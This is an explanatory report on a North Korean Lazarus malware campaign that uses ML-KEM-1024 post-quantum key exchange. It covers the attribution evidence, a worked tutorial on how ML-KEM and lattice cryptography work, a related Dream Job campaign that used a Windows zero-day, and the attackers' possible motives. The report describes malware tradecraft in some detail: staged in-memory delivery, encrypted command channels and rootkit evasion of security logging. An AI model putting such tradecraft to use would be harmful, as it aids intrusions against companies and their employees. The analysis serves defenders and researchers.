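GitHub can see far more than any one victim, including which accounts own a repository, when they use it and which internet addresses connect to it. If computers at several unrelated companies each added one entry to a private repository and then checked it repeatedly, the activity would look unusual even if GitHub could not read the messages. GitHub could close the repository, cancel the login credentials in the malware and warn the owners of the infected machines.

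Closing one repository would not cut the attackers off, because they had a reserve and other channels. If the companies involved acted one at a time, the attackers could use a remaining connection to send the infected computers new instructions. A victim therefore has to find every component on its network before cutting any connections, and then cut them all at once. Even then, it should assume that the attackers have copied any passwords stored on the infected computers.

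### The case for Lazarus

Antipov lists four grounds for Kaspersky's attribution: the set of tools, the multi-stage infection, the choice of targets and the presence of LPEClient. Some of these grounds are much stronger than others.

LPEClient and the other familiar tools are the best evidence of a link to Lazarus. Kaspersky had already seen LPEClient in attacks on defence contractors and the cryptocurrency industry. FlashHole's version had new functions, which would be difficult to add using only a captured copy of an older version. The developers therefore probably had the source code, which suggests they were part of Lazarus or had close access to its programmers.

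Reused tools are weaker evidence of who carried out an attack when anyone can download them. Cisco Talos, the research group of the networking company Cisco, found Lazarus increasingly using open-source software to break in, including DeimosC2, a program for controlling infected computers. Finding DeimosC2 on a network would therefore reveal little about who put it there. Talos also noted that Lazarus kept reusing servers and other infrastructure that security companies had already exposed. This reuse helps investigators connect attacks, but an impostor could imitate it.

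Hackers have impersonated Lazarus before. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, contained a forged technical marker that matched Lazarus software. Kaspersky exposed the forgery, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Impersonating Lazarus in FlashHole would have been much harder, because an impostor would have needed several working Lazarus tools, including some updated versions, rather than one copied marker.

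The staged infection is weak evidence of who was responsible, since many hacking groups work that way. The targets are somewhat stronger evidence. Spies from several countries target South Korean companies, but the abuse of the country's mandatory security software fits a North Korean pattern. Kaspersky described Lazarus campaigns of this type in 2020, 2022 and 2023. Even so, the pattern is not unique to Lazarus among North Korean groups, as Andariel had exploited Innorix Agent before the SyncHole attackers did.

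Kaspersky also used the timing of the SyncHole attacks as evidence. The attackers were active mostly between midnight and 9 a.m. Greenwich Mean Time, which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Pyongyang. Seoul and Tokyo are in the same time zone, so the hours cannot distinguish North Korea from its neighbours. Kaspersky's data included the times at which computers became infected, which depend partly on when South Korean employees were at work and browsing the web. The times at which operators sent commands are better evidence. Kaspersky inferred from a mistake in one command that at least some of those operators were typing by hand.

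This evidence does not show which North Korean unit was responsible. Kaspersky attributes the attacks to Lazarus without naming a specific unit. MITRE ATT&CK notes that North Korean units share malware, so two of them could have used the same copy of LPEClient.

### One company's view

Many South Korean companies use AhnLab or another domestic security product, and Kaspersky might never learn of an infection at one of them. The three known victims are in construction, software and communications equipment, which may reflect Kaspersky's customer base as much as the attackers' interests. A security company with more customers in banking or defence might have found victims in different industries.

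GitHub may be better able to count the victims, because each computer infected with TechHub had its own identifier in a repository. Its records would miss any victim that the attackers controlled only through Dropbox or a hacked website. They could also include test machines, since security researchers often run malware on them.

The attribution still lacks outside confirmation. The accounts by Gibson, Antipov and CNews rely on Kaspersky and cite no other security company or South Korean authority that has confirmed it. The National Intelligence Service blamed North Korea for abusing CrossWeb EX, but its statement concerned the attacks of late 2022. Kaspersky also worked with South Korea's internet security agency on the SyncHole flaws, but the agency's help in fixing them does not establish who exploited them.

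Another security company could test Kaspersky's conclusion by comparing the FlashHole malware with its own collection of Lazarus tools. Finding the same components on a customer's systems would be stronger support, because that evidence would not come from Kaspersky. GitHub could provide login records for the accounts that ran the repositories, which might show whether the same people had used those accounts in other North Korean operations.

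## How ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key

Messages between computers on the internet usually pass through routers, company networks and internet providers, and anyone who controls one of these can copy them. A cipher such as AES, the most common encryption standard, makes the copies unreadable, but only if both computers already have the same secret key. They can't just send each other the key, because an eavesdropper would copy that too. A bank and its customer have this problem, and so do an infected computer and the attackers' command server.

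AES is a symmetric cipher, which means that one key both locks and unlocks the data. Public-key cryptography works with two related keys, and the owner can publish one without giving away the other. A key encapsulation mechanism (KEM) uses such a pair to create the shared key that AES needs. ML-KEM is the version that NIST, the American standards agency, approved in August 2024. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024), also known as FIPS 203, describes the exchange in three steps:

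1. The receiver generates a public key and a private key, and gives the sender the public one.
2. The sender uses the public key to produce a secret key and a ciphertext (a scrambled message), and sends back only the ciphertext.
3. The receiver uses the private key to recover the same secret key from the ciphertext.

An eavesdropper sees the public key and the ciphertext but should not be able to work out the secret key from them. From then on, the two machines encrypt everything with a symmetric cipher.

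### What a quantum computer would break

Older systems solve the same problem with RSA or elliptic curves. Both depend on a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) notes that anyone who finds the primes can derive the private key. In RSA-2048, a common version, N is 2,048 binary digits long. Breaking it with the best attack on ordinary computers would take about 2¹¹² operations, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). In an elliptic-curve exchange, each machine starts from the same public point on a curve, adds it to itself a secret number of times and sends the result. An eavesdropper would have to work out the secret number from the result.

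In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break both systems, according to *Our estimate for factoring RSA-2048 with cat qubits* (2026), an article by the quantum computing company Alice & Bob. A quantum computer uses qubits instead of ordinary bits, which makes it much faster at a few kinds of calculation, including finding the length of a repeating cycle. Shor's algorithm turns factoring into that task.

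The number 15 is small enough to illustrate the method. When successive powers of 7 are divided by 15, the remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the cycle has length 4. Half that length is 2, and 7² leaves a remainder of 4. Subtracting 1 from this remainder gives 3 and adding 1 gives 5, which are the factors of 15. For larger numbers, the last step takes a little more arithmetic. Some starting numbers (7 in this example) fail, so the attacker tries another. With RSA-2048, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find.

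Longer RSA keys would not solve the problem, because Shor's algorithm slows down only moderately as the key grows. In *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024), the NSA, the agency responsible for protecting US national security systems, tells the owners of those systems to replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography instead of using longer keys.

AES has no known cycle of this kind for a quantum computer to find. The main quantum threat to it is Grover's algorithm, a faster way to search through possible keys. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and Grover's algorithm would need about 2⁶⁴ steps to find the right one. The steps must run one after another, so at a million steps per second the search would take about 585,000 years. Sharing the work among 100 quantum computers would make it only ten times faster. A 256-bit key raises the number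 of steps to 2¹²⁸, and the NSA considers AES with keys of this length safe against quantum computers.

A strong cipher doesn't protect a conversation if an attacker can recover the key from the exchange that set it up. Quantum computers are a concern before they exist because an eavesdropper can record the exchange and the encrypted conversation today, then decrypt them once a suitable machine becomes available. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later", and the *Cloudflare Report* from heise, a German technology news site, describes it as the threat that post-quantum encryption counters on the web. If someone records a conversation in 2026 and gets access to a quantum computer in 2036, a login code that expired after a minute will be worthless, but the design of a weapon might still be secret. The NSA does not know when such a machine will exist and notes that experts disagree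 significantly about the timing, but many of its systems protect data that must stay secret for decades.

### How large the machine would have to be

Physical qubits make frequent errors, so designers combine many of them into one reliable "logical" qubit. *Quantum computers will not be that different* (2026) estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 1,330 logical qubits, most of them for memory, and a billion elementary operations with an error rate below one in ten trillion. Breaking elliptic-curve cryptography would take a similar number of qubits but about a tenth as many operations.

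Estimates of how many physical qubits an attack needs have dropped quickly. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) traces the figure for RSA-2048 from 20 million in 2019 to 1 million in May 2025. A March 2026 design in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) would break RSA-2048 in 97 days with about 102,000 qubits, and could attack elliptic curves with between 10,000 and 26,000. By October, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) had estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days, using cat qubits, which suppress one kind of error by design.

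These figures describe machines that don't exist yet, and they assume different hardware. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes this point about a design called Pinnacle, which would break RSA-2048 in nearly a month with fewer than 100,000 superconducting qubits. Pinnacle requires each qubit to connect to ten others, including some that aren't neighbours, so it might be harder to build than a larger machine with simpler wiring. The falling numbers therefore show progress in algorithms and error correction, but they don't directly tell us when such a machine will exist.

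### Hiding a secret behind small errors

NIST began looking for replacements in 2016 and received 82 candidates. After three rounds of public analysis, it chose CRYSTALS-Kyber for key exchange. NIST then made some changes to the design and renamed it ML-KEM, which runs on ordinary computers.

ML-KEM does its arithmetic with remainders after division by 3,329, a number the standard calls q. The numbers run from 0 to 3,328 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. The receiver's public key consists of a table of random numbers, A, and a list of results, t, which the receiver calculates from a secret list, s, and a list of small random errors, e:

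t = As + e

Each line is an equation with a slightly wrong answer. If the answers were exact, anyone could find s with the elimination method that schools teach for simultaneous equations. That method adds and subtracts multiples of the equations, which makes the errors grow until the result is useless.

Even a single equation shows the effect. If A is just the number 1,000 and s is 2, the exact answer is 2,000, and dividing it by 1,000 gives back the 2. Adding an error of 1 makes the published answer 2,001. Dividing that by 1,000 in this clock arithmetic gives 771 instead of 2, because 1,000 × 771 leaves a remainder of 2,001 when divided by 3,329.

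With only one unknown, an attacker could ignore division and try small values of s until one nearly fits. ML-KEM-1024, the strongest version and the one in the FlashHole malware, has 1,024 secret numbers, each between −2 and 2. That allows 5¹⁰²⁴ combinations, a number with 716 digits. Better attacks than guessing treat the problem as geometry. The table A defines a lattice, a regular grid of points in a very large number of dimensions. The exact answer As is one of these points, and the errors move t slightly away from it, so an attacker can find s by finding the grid point closest to t. This is easy on a sheet of squared paper, but nobody knows an efficient way to do it in as many dimensions as ML-KEM uses, even with a quantum computer.

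The computer scientist Oded Regev introduced this "learning with errors" problem in 2005. ML-KEM uses a variant in which polynomials with 256 coefficients replace single numbers, and the "module lattice" in its full name refers to this variant. The extra structure makes keys smaller and calculations faster.

### Sending one bit

A toy version with single numbers shows how the sender can use t without knowing s. It is heavily simplified and completely insecure. The receiver chooses the following values:

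- a = 1,000 (public)
- s = 2 (secret)
- e = 1 (secret)
- t = 1,000 × 2 + 1 = 2,001 (public)

The sender wants to transmit the bit 1. It picks three small random numbers for this message only: r = 1, e₁ = −1 and e₂ = 1. To represent the bit, it adds 1,665, about half of 3,329. For the bit 0, it would add nothing.

u = ar + e₁ = 1,000 − 1 = 999

v = tr + e₂ + 1,665 = 2,001 + 1 + 1,665 = 3,667, which leaves a remainder of 338

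The sender transmits u and v. The receiver multiplies u by the secret s and subtracts the result from v:

v − su = 338 − 2 × 999 = −1,660, which is the same as 1,669 on the 3,329-hour clock

Since 1,669 is much closer to 1,665 than to 0, the receiver reads the bit as 1. If the sender had chosen 0, v would have been 2,002 and the result 4, which is close to 0.

The method works because the large parts cancel out. Both tr and su contain the product of a, s and r, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the bit and the small numbers:

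v − su = er + e₂ − se₁ + (0 or 1,665)

In the example, the small numbers add up to 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, which is the distance between 1,669 and 1,665. The receiver would misread the bit only if their sum exceeded about 832, a quarter of the clock. An eavesdropper who doesn't know s cannot cancel the large parts, so v looks like a random number.

### From single bits to a shared key

The real system sends 256 bits at once, one in each coefficient of a polynomial. NIST forbids using this encryption method by itself, because a dishonest sender could gradually learn the receiver's private key from the receiver's responses.

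In the toy version, such a sender could transmit u = 500 and v = 0. A receiver with s = 1 would compute −500 and read 0, while a receiver with s = 2 would compute −1,000 and read 1. If the sender could tell which bit the receiver had read, perhaps because the connection failed for only one of them, it would learn something about s. Repeating this with different values could reveal the whole secret.

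ML-KEM prevents this by fixing every step of the sender's calculation after one random choice. In encapsulation, the sender picks a random 32-byte value, m, and runs it and a fingerprint of the receiver's public key through a hash function, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. That output supplies both the shared secret key and the seed for all the small random numbers. The sender then uses those numbers to encrypt m and sends the ciphertext. For a given public key, each m can therefore produce only one correct ciphertext.

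In decapsulation, the receiver decrypts the ciphertext to recover m. It then hashes m and derives the same small numbers as the sender did, encrypts m again and compares the result with the ciphertext it received. If they match, it keeps the shared key. An altered or invented ciphertext will almost certainly not match, and the receiver then replaces the key with an unrelated one, calculated from that ciphertext and a random value it keeps secret.

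The receiver sends no error message at this stage. The two sides end up with different keys, and the conversation fails in the same way whatever the sender did. NIST calls this "implicit rejection" and requires the program to destroy the result of the comparison, so that nothing reveals why the exchange failed.

An exchange can also fail without any tampering if the small errors add up to too large a total. NIST estimates the probability at less than one in 10⁵² for ML-KEM-1024, so in practice users will never see such a failure.

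### The three versions

NIST approved three parameter sets. All use polynomials with n = 256 coefficients and the same q. They differ mainly in k, the number of polynomials in the secret.

| | ML-KEM-512 | ML-KEM-768 | ML-KEM-1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| q | 3,329 | 3,329 | 3,329 |
| k | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Public key | 800 bytes | 1,184 bytes | 1,568 bytes |
| Ciphertext | 768 bytes | 1,088 bytes | 1,568 bytes |
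| Shared secret key | 32 bytes | 32 bytes | 32 bytes |
| NIST security category | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The number in each name is n multiplied by k. ML-KEM-1024 is in category 5, the highest, which means that breaking it should take at least as much computing power as breaking AES with a 256-bit key. The shared secret is 32 bytes (256 bits) in every version, so the two computers can use it directly as a 256-bit AES key.

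In ML-KEM-1024, the list t contains 1,024 numbers of 12 bits each, taking up 1,536 bytes. The remaining 32 bytes of the public key are a seed from which the sender regenerates the table A. Sending the table itself would take another 6,144 bytes. The ciphertext happens to be the same length as the public key. The sender rounds the numbers in the ciphertext to save space, which adds a little more error, but the receiver can tolerate it.

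NIST recommends ML-KEM-768 as the default because it offers a large safety margin with reasonable performance. ML-KEM-1024 is for users who want more protection and can accept slightly longer messages. Its public key is 1,568 bytes, compared with 32 bytes for a typical elliptic-curve key, but that is still tiny next to an ordinary web page.

### How secure is the mathematics?

Cryptographers have a proof that links ML-KEM's security to the learning-with-errors problem, though NIST describes the proof as theoretical and dependent on some idealised assumptions. They haven't proved that the problem is hard, but they are confident that it is because years of attempts to solve it have failed. NIST reviews the standard every five years, or sooner if someone finds a weakness.

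The most recent challenge came at the end of November 2026, when Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on lattice problems that it had found with unreleased versions of its AI model Claude. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the work only slightly weakens the mathematics behind two encryption standards and that data encrypted with them remains safe. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also concludes that the new algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. The result is asymptotic, meaning it describes how the computation needed for an attack grows with the size of the problem, and a better growth rate need not make an attack practical at the sizes people use. According to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026), the attacks would need quantum computers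 that don't exist and would run for longer than the life of the galaxy.

Shor's algorithm would need days or months to break RSA, so the finding is no reason to go back to the older systems. On 3 December, Cloudflare (2026), which carries and protects traffic for many websites, moved its deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027 because AI-accelerated research had made the change more urgent. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that Amazon, Apple and OpenAI joined the NSA in urging a fast move to post-quantum encryption.

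### An ordinary part of the web

Most people with an up-to-date browser already use ML-KEM without noticing. Cloudflare's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* lists Chrome and Edge from version 131 and Firefox from version 132 as supporting post-quantum key exchange. A common hybrid method, X25519MLKEM768, runs an elliptic-curve exchange called X25519 alongside ML-KEM-768 and combines the two results into one key, so an attacker has to break both. If someone found a serious flaw in ML-KEM, X25519 would still stop anyone without a quantum computer.

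Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* reported in the last week of October 2025 that post-quantum encryption covered more than half of the traffic between human users and Cloudflare's network. By spring 2026 the share had passed 65%, according to heise's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029*. Cloudflare had turned the technology on by default in 2022, but most of the growth came later, when browser makers added support through routine updates. The figures cover only connections between visitors and Cloudflare. The connection between Cloudflare and a website's own server may still use older encryption, and other networks may have lower shares.

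Programmers can add ML-KEM to their software without working through the mathematics, so its presence in a program doesn't show that the developers are skilled cryptographers. IntegrityChain's *fips203 0.4.0* is a free library that implements the final standard for servers, desktop computers, browsers and small embedded devices. Project Eleven's *PQ Crypto Registry* lists several other libraries, including liboqs, which outside reviewers have audited.

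Governments are also adopting the standard. The NSA specifies ML-KEM-1024, together with AES-256, for American national security systems at every level of classification. New purchases for those systems must comply from 1 January 2027 unless the rules make an exception, and the new algorithms become generally mandatory by the end of 2031. In a March presentation, Stern (2026) did not expect major revisions to the list of algorithms during the transition. A US executive order also sets a 2030 migration deadline, according to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466*.

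Browser makers prefer hybrids, but the NSA trusts ML-KEM enough to use it alone. It argues that security products fail more often because of programming or configuration mistakes than because of broken mathematics, and that running two methods together makes such mistakes more likely. The NSA does accept a hybrid in IKEv2, a protocol for setting up encrypted tunnels between networks, because the first message there has no room for ML-KEM-1024's long public key. The machines first make a small conventional exchange, then use it to protect the larger ML-KEM exchange.

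### The missing proof of identity

ML-KEM creates a shared secret with whoever supplied the public key, but it doesn't verify who that was. Suppose a customer's laptop asks a bank's server for a public key, and an attacker on the same Wi-Fi network intercepts the reply. The attacker keeps the bank's key and sends the laptop the attacker's own public key instead. The laptop then agrees on one secret with the attacker, who agrees on another with the bank. Both exchanges work correctly, yet the attacker can read and change every message while passing it along.

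The check in decapsulation does not prevent this, because anyone with the public key can produce a correct ciphertext. The check detects only ciphertexts that someone has altered or computed incorrectly.

Websites use digital signatures to deal with this problem. A server signs part of the opening exchange with a private key, and the browser verifies the signature with a certificate from an organisation it trusts. Most of these signatures still use RSA or elliptic curves, so a quantum computer could forge them. The NSA's list therefore includes ML-DSA, a separate post-quantum signature method.

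Signatures have been a less urgent problem than key exchange because an attacker can't use a forged signature retroactively. Someone who forges a bank's signature in 2036 can impersonate the bank from then on but can't go back and join a conversation from 2026. This helps explain why Cloudflare protected key exchange first. In the spring of 2026, before it brought its deadline forward, Cloudflare planned to convert authentication in stages, starting with its connections to customers' servers in mid-2026 and reaching visitors' connections a year later.

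Even with signatures, the exchange protects only the contents of messages in transit. An observer can still see which internet addresses are communicating, when, and roughly how much data they send. Secrecy also depends on good random numbers, because an attacker who can predict the 32-byte value the sender picks can calculate the shared key without solving any lattice problem. Encrypting the traffic also doesn't protect a key from someone who can read either computer's memory.

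## What post-quantum encryption did for Lazarus

In FlashHole, ML-KEM protected a connection between an infected computer in a South Korean company and a server that the attackers had probably rented. The program on the infected computer was LPEClient, Lazarus's long-standing profiling tool. Gibson's account of Kaspersky's statement describes three steps:

1. LPEClient collects details of the computer, its security software and Windows' own protections, then compresses and encrypts them and sends them to the server.
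2. It uses ML-KEM-1024 to agree on a secret key with the server.
3. It downloads more malware over the encrypted connection and runs it directly in memory.

ML-KEM protects only the download in the last step. Gibson does not mention any other FlashHole program using it, and the emails, the fake CVs and the commands sent through GitHub were all delivered by other routes.

### How early was September 2024?

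Sojun Ryu of Kaspersky traces Lazarus's use of post-quantum encryption to at least September 2024. NIST had finalised ML-KEM three to seven weeks earlier, on 13 August 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026).

Ordinary browsers and messaging apps adopted post-quantum encryption before Lazarus did. NIST chose Kyber, the design behind ML-KEM, in 2022 and published a draft standard in August 2023. The messaging app Signal added Kyber-1024 to its encryption in September 2023, a year before the earliest Lazarus trace, and Chrome turned on a smaller version for desktop users in April 2024. Kaspersky's remark that Lazarus moved faster than many legitimate security products may well be true.

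Gibson doesn't say which version of Kyber the 2024 malware contained, or in which program Kaspersky found the trace. NIST changed some of Kyber's hashing steps in the final standard, so programs using different versions can't agree on a key. Using the final version would mean that the developers followed NIST's work closely, while the older version could be code that had been available for a year or more.

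### The zero-day behind four keys

Check Point Research described post-quantum encryption in another Lazarus campaign, a new wave of Operation Dream Job, on 11 August 2026, ten weeks before FlashHole became public. According to SecurityWeek's *Fresh Windows Zero-Day Exploited in North Korean Cyberattacks*, the wave began in early 2026 and mainly targeted aerospace and aviation organisations in Europe and India. Some of the targets worked on surveillance sensors, drones and robotics, according to Mascellino.

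The attackers posed as recruiters. According to *North Korean Lazarus Group Uses Windows Zero-Day in Operation Dream Job* (Paganini, 2026), the victim downloaded an archive containing a genuine, signed PDF viewer and a malicious library file. The viewer loaded the library, which displayed a convincing job description from Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer, and quietly started a small downloader called MISTPEN. MISTPEN received its instructions through files in a OneDrive account.

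At this point the attackers could run programs on the computer, but only with limited rights. To gain full control, they used CVE-2026-68820, a flaw in the part of Windows that handles network connections. Windows could release memory and then keep using it, and an attacker who placed new data there at the right moment could take over the system. Microsoft did not yet know about the flaw, so the attack code was valuable and Lazarus had reason to hide it from researchers.

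MISTPEN therefore loaded a separate module to fetch the attack code instead of carrying the code itself. According to Mascellino, the module first recorded identifying details of the computer, then requested four public keys from the command server. It used Kyber or ML-KEM to create fresh secret keys from them and returned the resulting ciphertexts. After this exchange, it requested the attack code, decrypted it and ran it in memory.

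The reason it needed four public keys is unclear. Four ML-KEM-1024 keys would take up 6,272 bytes. Breaking even one is far from feasible, so the extra keys add no useful secrecy. The developers may have wanted separate keys for separate jobs, such as sending and receiving.

The traffic also had two ordinary layers of encryption. MISTPEN already encrypted its messages with AES, and the module added GOST, a cipher that the Soviet government developed and Russia later published. Anyone can use GOST, so its presence doesn't point to Russian involvement.

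The delivery contained version 3.1 of FudModule, a Lazarus rootkit that works in the core of the operating system to hide an intrusion. It shut down 94 of the Windows sources that supply event records to security software and interfered with Smart App Control, the Windows feature that blocks untrusted programs. The attackers then installed ForestTiger, a backdoor Lazarus had used before.

The encryption did not keep the flaw secret. Check Point reported it to Microsoft on 28 July, Microsoft confirmed it three days later, and a fix came out on 11 August. The American cybersecurity agency CISA urged federal agencies to install the fix within two weeks.

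### Do the two discoveries involve the same code?

| | Dream Job wave | FlashHole |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Check Point, 11 August 2026 | Kaspersky, 21 October 2026 |
| Earliest known activity | Early 2026 | July 2025 |
| Targets | Defence and aerospace, mainly in Europe and India | South Korean construction, software and communications equipment |
| Program that exchanged keys | A module that MISTPEN loaded | LPEClient |
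| Method | Kyber/ML-KEM with four public keys | ML-KEM-1024 |
| Delivery | FudModule with a Windows zero-day | Further malware |

Both programs profile the computer, agree on a key, fetch more malware and run it in memory. In 2024 Securelist, Kaspersky's research blog, also described an attack in which MISTPEN downloaded a new variant of LPEClient. The module in the Dream Job wave could therefore be a relative of LPEClient, or even a version of it described differently. Mascellino doesn't name the module, and Ampcus Cyber's *Lazarus Operation Dream Job Uses AFD.sys Zero-Day and Troy Backdoor Against Defense* calls it only an in-memory loader.

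An investigator with both samples could test this by comparing the design choices around ML-KEM. If LPEClient also requested four keys, used GOST in the same way and arranged its messages in the same order, shared code would be by far the best explanation. Matching ML-KEM arithmetic alone would be weak evidence, since unrelated programmers can copy the same public library. Shared code would not establish that one team ran both campaigns, because North Korean units share malware.

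### Other malware with post-quantum encryption

Criminals have used ML-KEM too. Digital Today's *Kyber ransomware first confirmed use of post quantum cryptography* describes Kyber, a ransomware program named after the encryption method. Ransomware usually encrypts files with a fast symmetric cipher, then encrypts the file keys with the criminals' public key, so that only their private key can decrypt them. Kyber used ML-KEM-1024 to protect the file keys.

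Using ML-KEM instead of RSA makes almost no difference to victims. RSA with a 4,096-bit key would also keep them out of their files, and Kyber's operators demanded a response within about a week, far too soon for a quantum computer to matter. In theory, a victim who refused to pay could store RSA-locked files for a decade or two and then recover them with a quantum computer, and ML-KEM removes that remote possibility. Anna Shirokova, a researcher at the security company Rapid7, suspected that the operators chose it for marketing, because executives who didn't know the technology might find the phrase "post-quantum cryptography" more frightening. A version of the ransomware for VMware, software that runs several virtual computers on one machine, supports this view because it advertised ML-KEM but used 4,096-bit RSA.

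Marketing doesn't explain Lazarus's use of post-quantum encryption. The group had nothing to gain by advertising it to victims who weren't supposed to notice the intrusion, and the public learned of it only because researchers analyzed the malware.

Most malware that encrypts its traffic still relies on older methods. MITRE ATT&CK's *Encrypted Channel* lists many examples, including Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack-simulation tool that criminals often misuse, which can encrypt data with RSA. Others use TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web connections. Malware that uses post-quantum encryption will soon be harder to count, because TLS software is starting to include it. Since February 2025, Go, a programming language popular with malware authors, has offered an ML-KEM hybrid key exchange by default in its TLS connections. If the server supports it too, a criminal who writes a simple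 Go program gets post-quantum encryption without choosing it or knowing about it. The Lazarus developers evidently did choose it, since they built a separate exchange into their own channel.

### What four observers could learn

Any good key exchange protects a delivery better than a fixed key hidden in the malware. The table separates that benefit from what ML-KEM adds. It assumes that the programmers made no serious mistakes and both computers delete their temporary keys after use.

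| Observer | Fixed key in the malware | Fresh elliptic-curve exchange | Fresh ML-KEM-1024 exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone recording traffic today | Can read it after finding the malware | Cannot read it | Cannot read it |
| Someone able to alter traffic | Can read it after finding the malware | Can read it unless the malware verifies the server | Can read it unless the malware verifies the server |
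| Investigator who captures the machine's memory in time | Can recover the delivered malware | Can recover the delivered malware | Can recover the delivered malware |
| Future owner of a quantum computer with a recording | Can read it after finding the malware | Can read it | Cannot read it |

ML-KEM adds no practical protection to a sound elliptic-curve exchange against someone recording traffic today. Breaking X25519, the common elliptic-curve method, takes about 2¹²⁶ steps with the best known attack for ordinary computers. A billion computers, each performing a billion steps a second, would need about 2.7 trillion years. Breaking ML-KEM-1024 would take even longer, but X25519 already keeps an eavesdropper from reading the traffic.

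Lazarus had this protection available. CyberInsider's *Lazarus group breached semiconductor and software firms in South Korea* reports that ThreatNeedle, a backdoor deployed in Operation SyncHole, used a key exchange based on Curve25519, the curve that X25519 uses.

The observer may also be the company that carries the messages. Microsoft runs OneDrive, so the TLS encryption on a OneDrive connection doesn't hide a file's contents from Microsoft. The Dream Job attackers therefore had a good reason to add their own encryption, but an elliptic-curve key exchange would have hidden the contents just as well as a post-quantum one.

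Someone who can alter traffic has a better chance. When the Dream Job module requested the server's public keys, a security gateway on the victim's network could in principle have replaced them with its own. ML-KEM alone doesn't detect the substitution. The module could have detected it by checking a digital signature, but neither Mascellino nor Gibson mentions one. The gateway would also have needed the keys to the AES and GOST layers, so defenders could have tried this only after studying a copy of the malware. By then, it would usually have been easier to run the malware on an isolated computer and watch what arrived.

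Amir is right that the encryption "won't hide the malware itself". A processor can't run encrypted instructions, so the malware must decrypt whatever it downloads before using it. An investigator who copies the computer's memory while the delivered program is running can recover that program, however it was encrypted in transit.

Fresh keys help the attackers if the investigator arrives late. A company may have stored its network traffic, but an employee may have restarted the infected computer before anyone copied its memory. If the malware used a fixed key, an analyst could take it from a surviving copy and decrypt the recorded traffic. In the Dream Job exchange, the module created fresh secret keys in the computer's memory, and the restart would have erased them. Recovering them from the recording would require the private keys, which stayed on the server. Police who seized the server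 might find those private keys, unless the attackers created new ones for each victim and deleted the old ones. This is a real gain for Lazarus, but it comes from the fresh key exchange, and X25519 offers it too.

Lazarus's choice of ML-KEM hinders only someone who has a quantum computer in the future. That person could use it to recover the key from a recorded X25519 exchange, but the new quantum attack on ML-KEM's mathematics offers no realistic way to break ML-KEM. The Hacker News reports that a group of 21 independent cryptographers estimated that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations on ML-KEM-512, the weakest version. The best attacks already known need much less computation but are still far from feasible.

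Lazarus seems to have had little reason to worry about this observer. In both campaigns, the reported exchange protected malware on its way to the victim. Someone who decrypted the Dream Job recording in 2036 would obtain attack code for a flaw that Microsoft fixed in 2026. The code might help a historian or prosecutor connect old attacks, and it would matter more if the flaw had remained secret for ten years. Weapon designs can stay sensitive for decades, but neither account says that ML-KEM protected the documents Lazarus stole.

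### Why Lazarus might have chosen it

The wish to protect expensive attack code fits the Dream Job wave well, because the attackers built a separate module to deliver the zero-day and put the key exchange immediately before the delivery. They also seem to have used post-quantum encryption selectively. ThreatNeedle still used an elliptic curve in SyncHole, which began in November 2024, two months after the earliest post-quantum trace. Perhaps Lazarus reserved the newer method for delivering its better tools, though different programmers may have updated their tools at different times.

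FlashHole fits this explanation less well. Gibson doesn't report that LPEClient delivered a zero-day in that campaign. The threat to Lazarus's attack code also came from researchers with access to infected computers, and resistance to quantum computers doesn't protect the code from them.

A second possible motive was to hinder analysts. Loupia (2026), in *Lazarus déploie deux nouveaux malwares et adopte la cryptographie post-quantique*, says that the encryption seriously complicates analysis of the malware delivered. That is true for an analyst who has only a recording of the traffic, but any fresh key exchange would have the same effect. ML-KEM itself mostly adds inconvenience, because tools that recognise or imitate older exchanges won't work until someone adds the new one, which public libraries make fairly easy.

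Still, other Lazarus malware shows the same habit. Fox-IT's *RemotePE* (2026) describes a loader that finds the next program in an encrypted file on the victim's disk and unlocks it with DPAPI, a Windows feature that ties encryption keys to a particular user account. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Lazarus Group deploys new RemotePE malware in crypto attacks*, Fox-IT concluded that a copy of this file is useless without the victim's keys, much as captured traffic alone is of little use to an analyst in FlashHole. The RemotePE samples date from mid-2023 to mid-2024, so the habit is at least as old as Lazarus's known use of post-quantum encryption. The GOST layer in the Dream Job module is another sign of it, since a second cipher on top of AES adds little secrecy but gives an analyst another layer to identify and undo.

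Public libraries make ML-KEM easy to add, and Signal's code had been open to anyone since 2023. *Lazarus APT Group Strikes Again with Operation SyncHole* reports that Lazarus's wAgent loader also relied on a free library, using GMP's functions for calculations with very large numbers to carry out RSA encryption. Easy access explains how Lazarus could add post-quantum encryption so soon. It isn't a motive, but it means that Lazarus would have needed only a weak one.

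The developers may also have copied official advice. The NSA's rules for national security systems call for ML-KEM-1024, which the FlashHole developers used, but they could have chosen it simply because it is the largest version. The Dream Job module looks less like good practice, because GOST isn't on the NSA's list and the older form of the cipher uses 64-bit blocks, which cryptographers now generally avoid in new designs.

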